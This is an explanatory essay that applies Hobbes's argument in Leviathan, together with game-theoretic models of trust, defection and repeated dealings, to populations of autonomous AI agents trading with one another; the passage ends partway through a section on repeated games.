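# Hobbes's state of nature and populations of autonomous AI agents

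## Hobbes's argument and the question it raises for AI agents

The state of nature is a condition in which people deal with one another without a common power that can enforce rules on all of them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that this condition is a state of war, and that people can leave it only by submitting to an authority strong enough to keep them all in check.

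Hobbes wrote about human beings, but much of his argument depends on the situation they are in. Researchers have therefore asked whether it also applies to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model, now usually a large language model (LLM), to decide and act towards a goal over many steps. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) raised the question early for programs that learn by trial and error, and judged that they come close to what Hobbes predicted once they are caught in a cycle of mutual betrayal.

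### The argument of *Leviathan*, chapter 13

Hobbes makes the argument in a chapter of a few pages, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. People are near enough equal in their power to kill. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Hobbes finds them even more equal in mind, and his proof is half a joke: everyone is content with the share of wisdom he has.
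2. Equal ability gives equal hope. Nobody is so outmatched that he stops trying to get what he wants.
3. When two people want a thing that they cannot both have, they become enemies (competition). Whoever plants or builds can expect others to arrive with joined forces and take the product, and perhaps his life. The invader then faces the same danger from the next invader.
4. Everyone can see this coming, so everyone distrusts everyone else. Hobbes's word for this distrust is diffidence.
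5. The most reasonable protection is anticipation, which means mastering others, by force or trickery, before they can attack. Some people enjoy conquest and push it further than their safety requires. The rest would gladly live "within modest bounds", but they cannot hold out for long by defence alone, so they have to expand too.
6. People also fight for reputation (glory). Each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and he punishes contempt, partly as a lesson to onlookers.
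7. So as long as people live without a common power to keep them in awe, they are at war, "every man, against every man".

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. As a result, people cannot count on keeping the proceeds of their work, so nobody farms, builds or trades by sea, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

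In step 7, "war" means a known readiness to fight, which lasts for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. Readers often mistake it for constant fighting. Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Kings who watch each other from behind forts and guns are therefore in a posture of war even in a year without a battle. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), a simulation in which LLM agents can trade with or rob one another, measures conflict by the share of actions that are robberies. A low share would not by itself amount to peace by Hobbes's standard, because the agents might be holding back only while each stays armed against the rest.

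The argument also does not depend on most people being wicked. In *De Cive*, an earlier book first published in Latin in 1642, Hobbes argues that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, nobody can tell which are which, so even the most decent person has to suspect, anticipate and subdue others in order to be safe. The two kinds of character in step 5 can be called modest types, who prefer mutual peace to one-sided conquest, and dominators, who prefer the conquest. On Hobbes's account, a few dominators, or even the suspicion of them, can set a population of modest types against each other.

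Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever been in a state of nature at once. As examples of it, he cited civil wars, the relations between sovereigns, and "many places of America". The last example is a claim about societies without states that anthropologists still argue over. His best evidence is that people who live under laws and armed officers still carry weapons on journeys and lock their chests against their own servants. By doing so, they accuse mankind as much as Hobbes does in words.

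### The remedy

Hobbes thinks that reason requires people to promise one another peace to escape the state of nature, but that these promises will not hold by themselves. He explains why in the next chapter, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. In most agreements one side has to perform first. In the state of nature that side has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, so it "does but betray himself to his enemy". Any reasonable suspicion that arises after the agreement therefore voids it. Under a common power that suspicion is no longer reasonable, so the side that is to perform first is obliged to do so.

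In chapter 15, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, Hobbes says that the threatened punishment for breaking a covenant must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking it. In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, he writes the often-quoted line "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and then explains how to create a power that can enforce them. All the members covenant with one another to hand their power to one person or one assembly, on condition that the others do likewise. Hobbes considers some less demanding arrangements and rejects them. A small alliance fails because a slight addition to the other side's strength can decide the fight. A large crowd in which each member follows his own judgment fails because the members get in each other's way. An alliance against a common enemy lasts only until its members have beaten that enemy.

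Hobbes also held that the sovereign's authority must be absolute and undivided. But one can accept that agreements need an enforcer and still want that enforcer to have narrow powers.

### A population of AI agents

A population of AI agents here means a set of agents that serve different owners or goals and interact repeatedly. In an invented example, several hundred manufacturers each leave their purchasing to an AI agent. The agents buy surplus parts from one another, often paying before delivery. They share a warehouse with limited space and an ordering system that slows down under heavy load. An agent can harm others by taking payment and shipping nothing, tying up a competitor's stock with orders that it later cancels, or flooding the ordering system just when a competitor needs it. No operator polices this conduct, the owners live in a dozen countries, and most of the losses are too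 small to justify a lawsuit.

Real agents seldom operate in such a pure state of nature, because their owners answer to courts, and platforms can close their accounts. Hobbes's armed traveller also lived under the law, but he carried a sword because the law might not protect him in time. Agents, too, lack a common power to varying degrees. The lack is greatest where they act faster than anyone can review their actions, or where nobody can trace an agent to its owner.

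Most of the premises also apply to AI agents. Scarcity is enough to produce competition. Rough equality is plausible where many agents run on the same few models, and any agent with accounts and passwords is vulnerable to several others acting together. Diffidence can be an estimate, rather than a feeling, of how likely the other side is to do harm, and an agent that cannot inspect the other side's instructions has little to base that estimate on.

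Glory seems the poorest fit, since a purchasing program has no honour to defend, but on one reading it could still have a reason to retaliate in public. *The state of nature*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, interprets the fight for reputation as a sensible investment, because a reputation for retaliating makes a person look powerful, and powerful people attract allies.

### Two games and the security dilemma

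Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show more exactly where the problem lies. Suppose two of the purchasing agents, A and B, agree to swap parts. Each values its own part at 1 and the other's part at 2. Both must ship at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Cooperating means shipping, and defecting means keeping the part while hoping to receive the other one. If both ship, each ends up with 2. If only B ships, A has both parts, worth 3, and B has nothing. If neither ships, each still has its own part, worth 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

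| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B ships, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so both keep their parts and get 1, although both could have had 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

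With these payoffs, an agent gains exactly 1 by breaking the agreement, whatever the other agent does. Hobbes's remedy is an enforcer, and one that fines every defector more than 1 makes shipping the better choice in both columns. If the agents believe the fine will be enforced, they will both ship and neither will have to pay it.

Only one payoff changes if the parts work only with an activation key, which the sender releases once both shipments have arrived. A stolen part is then worthless, so an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 1 instead of 3.

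| Assurance game | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each agent now does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect. Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, there are two equilibria, one where both agents ship and one where neither does. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will ship with probability *p*, shipping is worth 2*p* to A on average and keeping the part is worth 1, so A should ship when *p* is above one half.

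That threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the payoff from being betrayed is −10 instead of 0, say because shipping also exposes the warehouse's access codes. A should now ship only if 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which requires *p* to be above 11/12. One hostile agent in ten is then enough to make all the well-meaning ones hold back, though it would not have been with the original stakes. So whether a few wicked men can spoil the peace, as Hobbes claims, depends on the payoffs, and his claim is most convincing where a single betrayal can be ruinous.

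The political scientist Robert Jervis made the same point about states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the fear of being exploited drives distrust most strongly, and that international life is less brutish than Hobbes's state of nature partly because states are harder to destroy than people. He also listed reasons why a hunter who wants the stag might still go for the rabbit. The others may not understand the situation, may lack self-control, or may themselves suspect someone in the group, and voicing any of these doubts makes things worse. States have a further problem because leaders who want peace today cannot bind their successors. An AI agent's owner can replace the model behind it overnight, so agents would seem to have this problem acutely.

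John Herz, a scholar of international relations, introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no higher authority over them gather power to be safe from attack. This makes other groups less safe, so they gather power as well, and the cycle repeats. Jervis's example is the British navy, which Britain needed to protect its shipping but which inevitably threatened every country with a coast. He contrasts it with bars on a window, which alarm only burglars. For the purchasing agents, better checks on incoming invoices would be like the window bars. Buying up reserve stock against a shortage would be closer to the navy, since it brings on the shortage that the other agents were worried about.

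Scholars disagree about which of the two games Hobbes had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes one reading on which people are fully rational and caught in something like a prisoner's dilemma, another on which they are shortsighted, and a third on which some people's passions destroy a peace that would otherwise hold. Competition, the attack for gain, looks like the prisoner's dilemma, and diffidence looks like the assurance game.

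The difference matters in practice. Giving each side good reason to trust the other can be enough for cooperation in an assurance game, but trust does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that is certain of the other's cooperation still gains by defecting. The same dispute has come up over the race between states to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race is an assurance game because superintelligence would also endanger the state that built it, so each state would hold back if it believed the other would.

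### The question and four answers

The question is whether a population of AI agents with no enforcer above it ends in a state of war, even when most of the agents would do better under peace and are built to prefer it. This question has four main answers.

Hobbes's argument implies that AI agents, like people, will go to war if nothing enforces peace among them. Game theorists have since turned his reasoning into formal models, and in some of these, very little ill will is enough to start a fight.

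A second answer is that repeated dealings can discourage cheating. The purchasing agents will meet again next week, and an agent that cheats now can lose its partners. Hobbes himself gave this argument some weight in his reply to the "Foole", who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him.

The third answer relies on abilities that programs might have and people lack. Hobbes's decent men arm themselves because they cannot know one another's intentions. A program might be able to show its code to another program before they deal, or bind itself in advance to a course of action. Promises could then hold without a power to enforce them.

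The fourth answer is that the outcome depends on how the agents are made. Hobbes came close to this idea when he asked why bees and ants live together peacefully without government. He answered partly that they do not compete for honour and that their common good does not differ from their private good. Hobbes took human motives as given, whereas developers choose their agents' goals and train their dispositions. On this view, whether agents need an enforcer depends on what the developers aimed for and how well the training worked.

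## The case that agents without an enforcer end in war

Hobbes modelled his political philosophy on geometry, in which conclusions follow from definitions by strict steps. Since the 1960s, philosophers and economists have tried to supply the proof he had in mind by finding a game-theoretic model in which war follows from a few premises about the players. Such a proof would apply to any player that meets the premises, including software that makes purchases.

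It is hard to find a good proof that agents without an enforcer end in war. Schaefer and Sohn, in *Unravelling into war* (2021), set five conditions for one. The players should differ in their motives, and uncertainty about those motives should change what they do. War should be the only equilibrium, and it should not depend on people who enjoy conquest. The result should also come from a deduction rather than a computer simulation.

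The conditions about conquest and about war being the only equilibrium matter most for AI agents. If war requires many agents that like to dominate, developers can try to avoid building such agents. If peace is also an equilibrium, nothing yet forces the agents out of it. The requirement that the argument be a deduction matters mostly for staying faithful to Hobbes.

### When all the players have the same motives

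In the simplest models, every player has the same preferences. Two players meet, and each can attack or keep the peace. The models differ in how a player ranks the four possible results.

| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | attacking a peaceful player | mutual peace | mutual attack | staying peaceful under attack |
| Assurance game | mutual peace | attacking a peaceful player | mutual attack | staying peaceful under attack |
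| Chicken | attacking a peaceful player | mutual peace | staying peaceful under attack | mutual attack |

The philosopher John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the "classical example" of the prisoner's dilemma. David Gauthier, who published a pioneering study of Hobbes in 1969, compared the state of nature to the problem of international disarmament. If the state of nature is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, war follows even when nobody makes a mistake, because mutual attack is the only equilibrium.

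But this result depends on the assumption that everyone would attack a neighbour they knew to be harmless, and Hobbes's modest types would not. Diffidence also plays no role in the model, because knowing the other player's intentions would not change what either player does. For AI agents, the model is right wherever one-sided cheating serves each agent's goal best, as in the parts swap without an activation key. The model does not help us estimate how common such agents are.

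In the 1980s, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton replaced the single encounter with a long series of them, which is more realistic because players can earn reputations. If the series has a known end, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Schaefer and Sohn point out that this reasoning holds even if the players know only the maximum number of rounds. If there is no such limit, a result called the folk theorem allows steady cooperation, steady war and endless patterns in between, so the model does not predict any particular outcome.

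Hampton attributed the war to short-sighted players, who defect because they treat a long game as a single encounter. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, accepts that some people make this mistake but argues that far-sighted people will not generally cooperate either, because they have no assurance that others will. Schaefer and Sohn add that, on Hampton's account, violence breaks out only where someone foolish is involved, a view Hobbes seems never to have held. Short-sightedness may describe some software better than it describes people, though. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks, or whose training rewarded each deal separately, does treat a long game as a series of single encounters.

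Kavka also doubted that attacking first is always the safe choice. An attacker provokes his victims to defend themselves violently, and he shows everyone else that he is the dangerous person to get rid of first. Two-player models don't capture this objection because they contain no bystanders.

Moehler himself proposes the assurance game, based on Hobbes's distinction between two laws of nature. The second law tells people to lay down their right to all things if others will too, and the third tells them to keep their covenants. Moehler thinks the two laws address different problems. Before a society exists, people would gladly disarm but need to know that others will too. Cheating on covenants becomes the problem only once there is a society. He assigns a player 4 for mutual peace, 3 for attacking a peaceful player, 0 for mutual attack and −2 for being attacked while peaceful. With these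 payoffs, a player should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

The assurance game shows only that war can happen, because universal peace is also an equilibrium. Its players must choose simultaneously and without communicating, whereas real agents could talk first. The game also has no dominators, though Hobbes thought the state of nature had some.

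Assuming that the players are very cautious can rescue the prediction of war. *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers, 2011) suggests that they follow a maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. A Hobbesian player's worst result is to choose peace and be killed, so under this rule everyone attacks. But an agent that follows maximin ignores probabilities, and would refuse to ship parts to a partner it was 99.9% sure it could trust. That may be sensible when betrayal is fatal, but it is strange when the agent would only lose a pallet of surplus parts.

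A less extreme way to save the argument is to appeal to how populations adapt over time. Schaefer and Sohn note that evolutionary models of the assurance game generally settle on the safer equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates, but that slightly different assumptions often produce universal cooperation. I would not put much weight on this defense for AI agents until someone knows which assumptions fit them.

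In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Slomp and La Manna (2009), in *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss*, reconstruct the state of nature as a game of chicken in which the players lack full information. A chicken player would rather submit than fight. Eggers objects that someone who waits for the attack may be dead before he can submit, so a fight on equal terms is the better bet. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that people also resist for glory. Even those with no desire for conquest fight back to protect their reputation, which keeps the strong from ruling the rest without a fight.

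The preferences in chicken look odd for Hobbes's people, but they may suit a purchasing agent well. The agent can give up its place in a queue without being destroyed, and a long dispute might cost its owner more than the place was worth. The likely result in such a population is a few aggressive agents that take what they want and many others that let them, which would be bad but would not be a war.

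### Mixed populations

Eggers thinks that because the state of nature contains both modest types and dominators, no single game can represent it. Two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma, and two modest types are in an assurance game. A modest type and a dominator are in a lopsided game called the assurance dilemma. The dominator attacks whatever the modest type does, so the modest type has to attack too. A modest type who cannot tell which of these games he is in has even more reason to strike first.

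This still does not explain why modest types came to distrust one another. Eggers traces the distrust to fights over things that both sides need to survive. Often people who meet have nothing to compete for, or the contested thing is dispensable and a modest type would rather give it up than fight. But when two starving people find one meal, both fight regardless of character, because giving way means certain death and fighting offers a chance of survival. Eggers describes this as a zero-sum game, because one player necessarily loses what the other gains.

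Such encounters need not be common. Even a shortage limited to one place or one season gives everyone who can foresee it a reason to build up stocks, if necessary by robbing peaceful neighbours. And since people produce less when they expect to lose what they produce, the robberies cause more shortages. This seems to me the most convincing account of where diffidence comes from. But getting from occasional desperate fights to a war of everyone against everyone still requires the maximin rule.

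An enforcer can also do less about a fight over a vital good than about the other games, because there is no outcome that both sides would prefer to the fight. It can only settle who gets the good, or protect producers well enough that there is more of it next year. Two purchasing agents are in this position if each has orders to keep a factory running no matter what, only one batch of a part is left, and neither is allowed to report failure to its owner.

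Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, sets up a Bayesian game between modest types and dominators. Players can't see each other's type, so each acts on the probabilities and updates them on the evidence. He proves that attacking first is best for everyone, including modest types, if either the share of dominators is substantial or people value their own lives highly enough.

The parts swap with an activation key shows how the two cases are connected. With a betrayal payoff of −10, a modest agent had to be more than 11/12 sure that the other side wasn't hostile, so it does better to hold back once more than one agent in 12 is hostile. For a payoff of −*L*, it does better to hold back once the hostile share of the population exceeds 1/(2 + *L*), which is one agent in 102 when *L* is 100.

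So the number of dominators needed to start a war shrinks as the stakes rise, but it never reaches zero while the stakes are finite. Schaefer and Sohn's main objection to Chung is that his proof therefore requires either a real minority of dominators or people who value their lives so highly that they would refuse the slightest risk for anyone else's sake. They do not believe people value their lives that highly, and they quote Hobbes as saying that the pains of life can lead men to "number death among the goods".

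In *War or peace?* (2006), Vanderschraaf stopped looking for a proof and ran simulations instead. He thought the proofs assumed too much about the players, who must know that the others are rational and that the others know this too. His players have varied payoffs, start without this knowledge and change their behaviour as they learn from each encounter. A modest player who meets a few aggressive ones, called dominators, learns that trusting others works badly and starts to strike first. The players he then meets learn the same from him. In this way, a small percentage of dominators can gradually bring the whole population to war.

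Schaefer and Sohn take the simulations to show that any share of dominators, however tiny, is enough to cause war. Vanderschraaf himself is a little more careful, saying that some populations in his model end in peace and others in war, depending on how they start, though he thinks war is inevitable "in most realistic circumstances". The players also learn in a very short-sighted way, which Schaefer and Sohn consider about as unrealistic as perfect rationality. This criticism has less force for the many AI agents that adjust to recent results in roughly this way.

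For a wide range of settings, war breaks out in the simulation only if there are at least a few dominators. But Schaefer and Sohn note in a footnote that war can break out without any dominators if modest players attack by accident often enough. Among AI agents, a high rate of errors that look like cheating could have the same effect.

### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn try to prove, rather than simulate, that war can arise with no dominators and only a tiny share of players who would cheat a partner they knew to be honest. Their main step is to separate what a player receives from how much the player likes the result. The material payoffs are the same as in the parts swap without the key: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Earlier models assumed that players want only to maximize their own material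 payoff. Here, players also care how they compare with the other side.

Each agent has a modesty parameter *a*. If *a* is zero or more, the agent is a modest type. When it receives *m* and the other agent receives *n*, its utility is

*u* = *m* − *a*|*m* − *n*|.

The agent wants more for itself but dislikes being either ahead of or behind the other agent, and dislikes it more as *a* increases. If *a* is below zero, the agent is a dominator. Its utility is then *m* + |*a*|(*m* − *n*), so it enjoys being ahead and dislikes being behind.

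For a modest agent A, the four outcomes then have these utilities:

| A's utility | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | −3*a* |
| A defects | 3 − 3*a* | 1 |

Suppose A is certain that B will cooperate. Cooperating gives A 2 and defecting gives it 3 − 3*a*, so A is willing to cooperate if *a* is at least 1/3. If *a* is lower, A defects even though it trusts B completely. A dominator would also defect, but an agent with *a* at 0.3 is not a dominator, because it dislikes being ahead, though not enough to give up the extra part. Schaefer and Sohn call such agents marginally modest.

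Now suppose that A is uncertain. Agents meet at random, nobody can see anyone else's *a*, and A expects a share *p* of the population to cooperate. On average, cooperating is worth 2*p* − 3*a*(1 − *p*) to A, and defecting is worth (3 − 3*a*)*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good when

2*p* − 3*a*(1 − *p*) ≥ (3 − 3*a*)*p* + (1 − *p*).

The 2*p* cancels from both sides, which leaves 6*ap* ≥ 1 + 3*a*. Dividing by 6*a* gives the condition

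*p* ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6*a*).

This is the agent's threshold, the smallest share of cooperators that makes it willing to cooperate. At *a* = 1/3 the threshold is 1, so the agent needs everybody to cooperate. At *a* = 1/2 it is 5/6, and at *a* = 1 it is 2/3. It stays above 1/2 however modest the agent is, because a very modest agent cares about little except avoiding a gap, which it does by copying what the other agent will probably do.

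In an equilibrium, the expected share of cooperators equals the actual share. Universal defection is always an equilibrium, because nobody wants to cooperate alone. Whether there is also an equilibrium with some cooperation depends on how *a* varies across the population.

The first case is a population in which *a* is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. If everyone expects everyone else to cooperate, even the least modest agent is willing to cooperate, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. This is much like Moehler's assurance game, in which both peace and war are possible.

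If we next lower the bottom of the range by 0.05, *a* runs evenly from about 0.28 to 1. About 7% of the agents are then below 1/3 and will defect whatever they expect, though none of them is a dominator. All the agents start by assuming that everyone will cooperate, then work out one step at a time who really would.

| Step | Expected share of cooperators | Lowest *a* that still cooperates | Resulting share of cooperators |
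|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.33 | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.39 | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | 0.47 | 74% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.69 | 43% |
| 5 | 43% | none | 0% |

At step 1 only the 7% drop out. Agents with *a* just above 1/3 cooperate only if almost everyone else does, and 93% is too few, so they drop out at step 2. Cooperation falls to 85%, which is too few for the next group, and so on. By step 5, even the most modest agents, who would tolerate one defector in three, expect more than half of their partners to defect. They therefore defect too, which leaves universal defection as the only equilibrium.

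Schaefer and Sohn prove that cooperation collapses however little they lower the bottom of the range. With a smaller group of unconditional defectors, cooperation falls more slowly at first but still ends at zero. In their illustration, the range starts at 0.2 and cooperation collapses after two intermediate steps.

The agents work through these steps by reasoning alone, before they have any dealings with each other. The argument makes a strong assumption, common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the agents are rational, all know this, all know that all know it, and so on. An agent that stopped after two steps would expect 85% of the others to cooperate, but if every agent stopped there, only 74% would. Cooperation would then fall further only if the agents noticed the shortfall and adjusted, which is closer to the learning in Vanderschraaf's simulations.

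The model helps explain why war can start even when most agents are not aggressors. In the example, 93% of the agents would cooperate with a partner they trusted fully. The other 7% cannot do much damage by cheating, since an agent would meet one of them only about once in 14 deals. But their presence makes the least trusting of the willing agents withdraw. Those withdrawals give the next least trusting agents a reason to withdraw too, and by the end nearly all the defection comes from agents that wanted to cooperate. Economists use the term "Hobbesian trap" for the general pattern, in which players who want only security attack because they fear being attacked.

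Schaefer and Sohn compare it to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so they offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of the best cars find this too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so the price falls and more owners drop out.

### How much depends on the spread of types

The proof that any number of unconditional defectors is enough holds for this particular population, and the population is an unusually fragile one. With *a* spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the share of agents at or above a given *a* is 3(1 − *a*)/2. For the agents from that point upwards to keep cooperating, their share has to reach the threshold of the least modest among them. The shortfall is

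1/2 + 1/(6*a*) − 3(1 − *a*)/2 = (3*a* − 1)²/(6*a*).

This square is zero at *a* = 1/3 and positive everywhere else. So even before anyone lowers the bottom of the range, cooperation can be sustained only if every agent cooperates. If all the agents came to expect that 1% would defect, trust would collapse even without any unconditional defectors.

Cooperation is more stable in other populations. Suppose again that 7% of agents are unconditional defectors, but that all the rest have *a* = 1. These agents cooperate as long as two thirds of the population does. Since 93% cooperate, none of them switches to defecting. Defection would spread only if more than a third of the population defected.

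A continuous spread can also be safe. If *a* is spread evenly from about 0.21 to 2, 7% of the agents are again below 1/3. Cooperation falls from 100% to 93% and then to 90%, but each drop is smaller than the last, and cooperation settles at about 85%. This example has as many unconditional defectors as the one that ended in war, but fewer agents with *a* just above 1/3, so each round of withdrawals gives fewer others a reason to withdraw.

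Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge this limit. They say that cooperation need not vanish if the share of sufficiently modest agents meets the threshold at some point, and they describe the population they assume as, roughly, "not too altruistic". I think it is more useful to describe it as an unbroken chain of agents, each only slightly more trusting than the last, with no group along it large and trusting enough to keep cooperation from collapsing.

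The argument requires that agents maximise their expected payoff, that each prefers to defect against an opponent who is certain to defect, and that at least a few agents defect unconditionally. It does not depend on the exact form of the utility function, or on the payoffs being 3, 2, 1 and 0, as long as their order stays the same. Schaefer and Sohn admit that their model fails their strictest test, which requires war to be inevitable without any unconditional defectors. The assurance game contains no unconditional defectors, but it does not make war inevitable.

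### Agents that cannot see one another's aims

AI agents may fit the premise of hidden motives more fully than any other premise in these models, since an agent can seldom inspect a stranger's instructions or training. In the example with 7% unconditional defectors, if every agent could see every other agent's *a*, two agents could cooperate whenever both had an *a* of at least 1/3, which is true of about 87% of pairs. When *a* is hidden, no pair can cooperate. The agents' motives are the same in both cases, so the whole loss comes from their inability to see each other's *a*.

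The unconditional defectors need not be hostile either. An owner may well produce one, without intending any harm, by telling an agent to get the best margin on every deal and saying nothing about fairness. Banning only malicious agents would therefore not prevent a war that starts this way.

Some of the models apply to AI agents, but less strongly. Chung's argument requires stakes that are very high compared with the gains from trade, so it fits agents that hold access codes or large sums better than it fits most purchasing deals. Whether agents would fight over vital goods, as in Eggers's model, depends on whether their owners have given them goals that allow for failure.

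The unravelling proof also assumes that everyone knows how modesty is distributed across the population, but nobody knows this about a new population of agents. An agent that overestimates the number of cheats may withdraw from a population that would have been peaceful, and its withdrawal then gives the others evidence for its mistaken estimate. An agent that underestimates the number may keep cooperating for a while in a population that, according to the proof, will end in war, and lose by doing so.

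The models that most firmly predict war assume that two strangers deal once and never again. Agents therefore cannot refuse to trade with a known cheat, and a cheat faces no later consequences. However, the several hundred purchasing agents in the example share a warehouse and trade with one another every week.

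## The case that repeated dealings keep the peace

Agents that meet every week can respond to a cheat by refusing to deal with it again. Hobbes recognized how strong this response can be. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he answers the Foole, who would break any promise if he gained by breaking it. The Foole thinks his case is clearest when the prize is large, because a man who wins a kingdom by treachery is then strong enough to ignore what others say about him and what they might do to him.

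### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Hobbes first limits the dispute to cases where someone's partner has already performed, or where a power can compel that person to perform. He does not defend promises between people when neither has any security that the other will perform.

Hobbes first argues that people should judge an action by the results they can foresee. If treachery will probably ruin a man, it is unreasonable even if luck saves him. He then argues that ruin is probable because nobody can defend himself alone in a state of war, so everyone needs allies. A man who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No alliance will accept or keep him except by mistake, and he cannot plan on other people's mistakes. Hobbes writes that "if he be left, or cast out of society, he perisheth." He gives the would-be king a similar answer, that rebellion can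 be expected to fail and that a successful rebel teaches others to do the same to him.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's claim that covenants need an enforcer to be valid. Pomona College's *The Laws of Nature* (2024), a set of lecture notes, points out that the Foole's potential allies must already be keeping their covenants with one another, since otherwise he would lose nothing by being left out. So Hobbes seems to admit that some people can cooperate without a sovereign. According to the notes, his reply also doesn't explain why the Foole should keep a covenant when he knows he can get away with breaking it.

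E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* reads the passage as proof that Hobbes's anarchy leaves ample room for cooperation. But it points out that Hobbes never says whether alliances warn one another about traitors. If they do not, a man could rob one alliance after another. The article argues that this would probably not pay, because he could keep only what he could carry and would risk death each time. A purchasing agent that moves money between accounts is not limited by what it can carry and does not risk death.

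In the next century, David Hume made a similar argument about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest. If they deal only once, the farmer who gets help first has no reason to return it. The other foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose their crops. If they expect to be neighbours for years, each helps now so that the other will keep helping. In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) reads Hobbes and Hume as relying on the same strategy, which is to keep agreements with innocent partners but not with anyone who has cheated an innocent partner.

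### How much future is enough

In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to make this argument against Hobbes's case for the state. Axelrod made the argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which also starts from Hobbes and asks when cooperation can emerge among egoists without a central authority.

Grim trigger is the simplest strategy to analyse. An agent that uses it cooperates until the other side defects, and then defects for ever. In the parts swap without the activation key, each agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 3. The continuation probability, *δ*, is the chance after each round that another one follows, so the expected number of rounds, including the present one, is 1/(1 − *δ*).

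Against a partner that uses grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. An agent that defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so the condition is

*δ* ≥ 1/2.

Cheating gains the agent 1 today and loses it 1 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the agent expects at least one more round on average. Agents that trade every week can easily meet this condition. The threat of permanent defection is also believable, because once one side has switched to it, the other can do no better than defect as well. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the same threshold, since cheating then gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. His version of *δ* also allows for impatience, because an agent that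 cares little about next month behaves like one that doubts the dealings will last that long.

Grim trigger is a poor strategy where accidents happen. If a courier loses one parcel, two agents that would both have gone on cooperating never trade again. Axelrod looked for a better strategy by inviting experts to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other in a tournament. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit for tat, won. It cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers all knew the first result. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it avoids needless conflict, retaliates when provoked, forgives afterwards, and is easy for the other side to understand. Its forgiveness is close to Hobbes's sixth law of nature, which requires people to pardon offenders who repent and give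 security for the future.

When a parcel is lost between two agents that both play tit for tat, they take turns punishing each other, and each averages 1.5 a round instead of 2 until another accident breaks the pattern. A slightly more lenient program, which sometimes lets a defection pass, gets out of the cycle sooner.

### Peace as one equilibrium among many

Repetition changes which game the agents are playing. Suppose two agents, A and B, expect ten rounds together, and each must choose at the start between grim trigger and constant defection. Their expected totals are as follows, with A's first.

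| Ten expected rounds | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A uses grim trigger | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| A always defects | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

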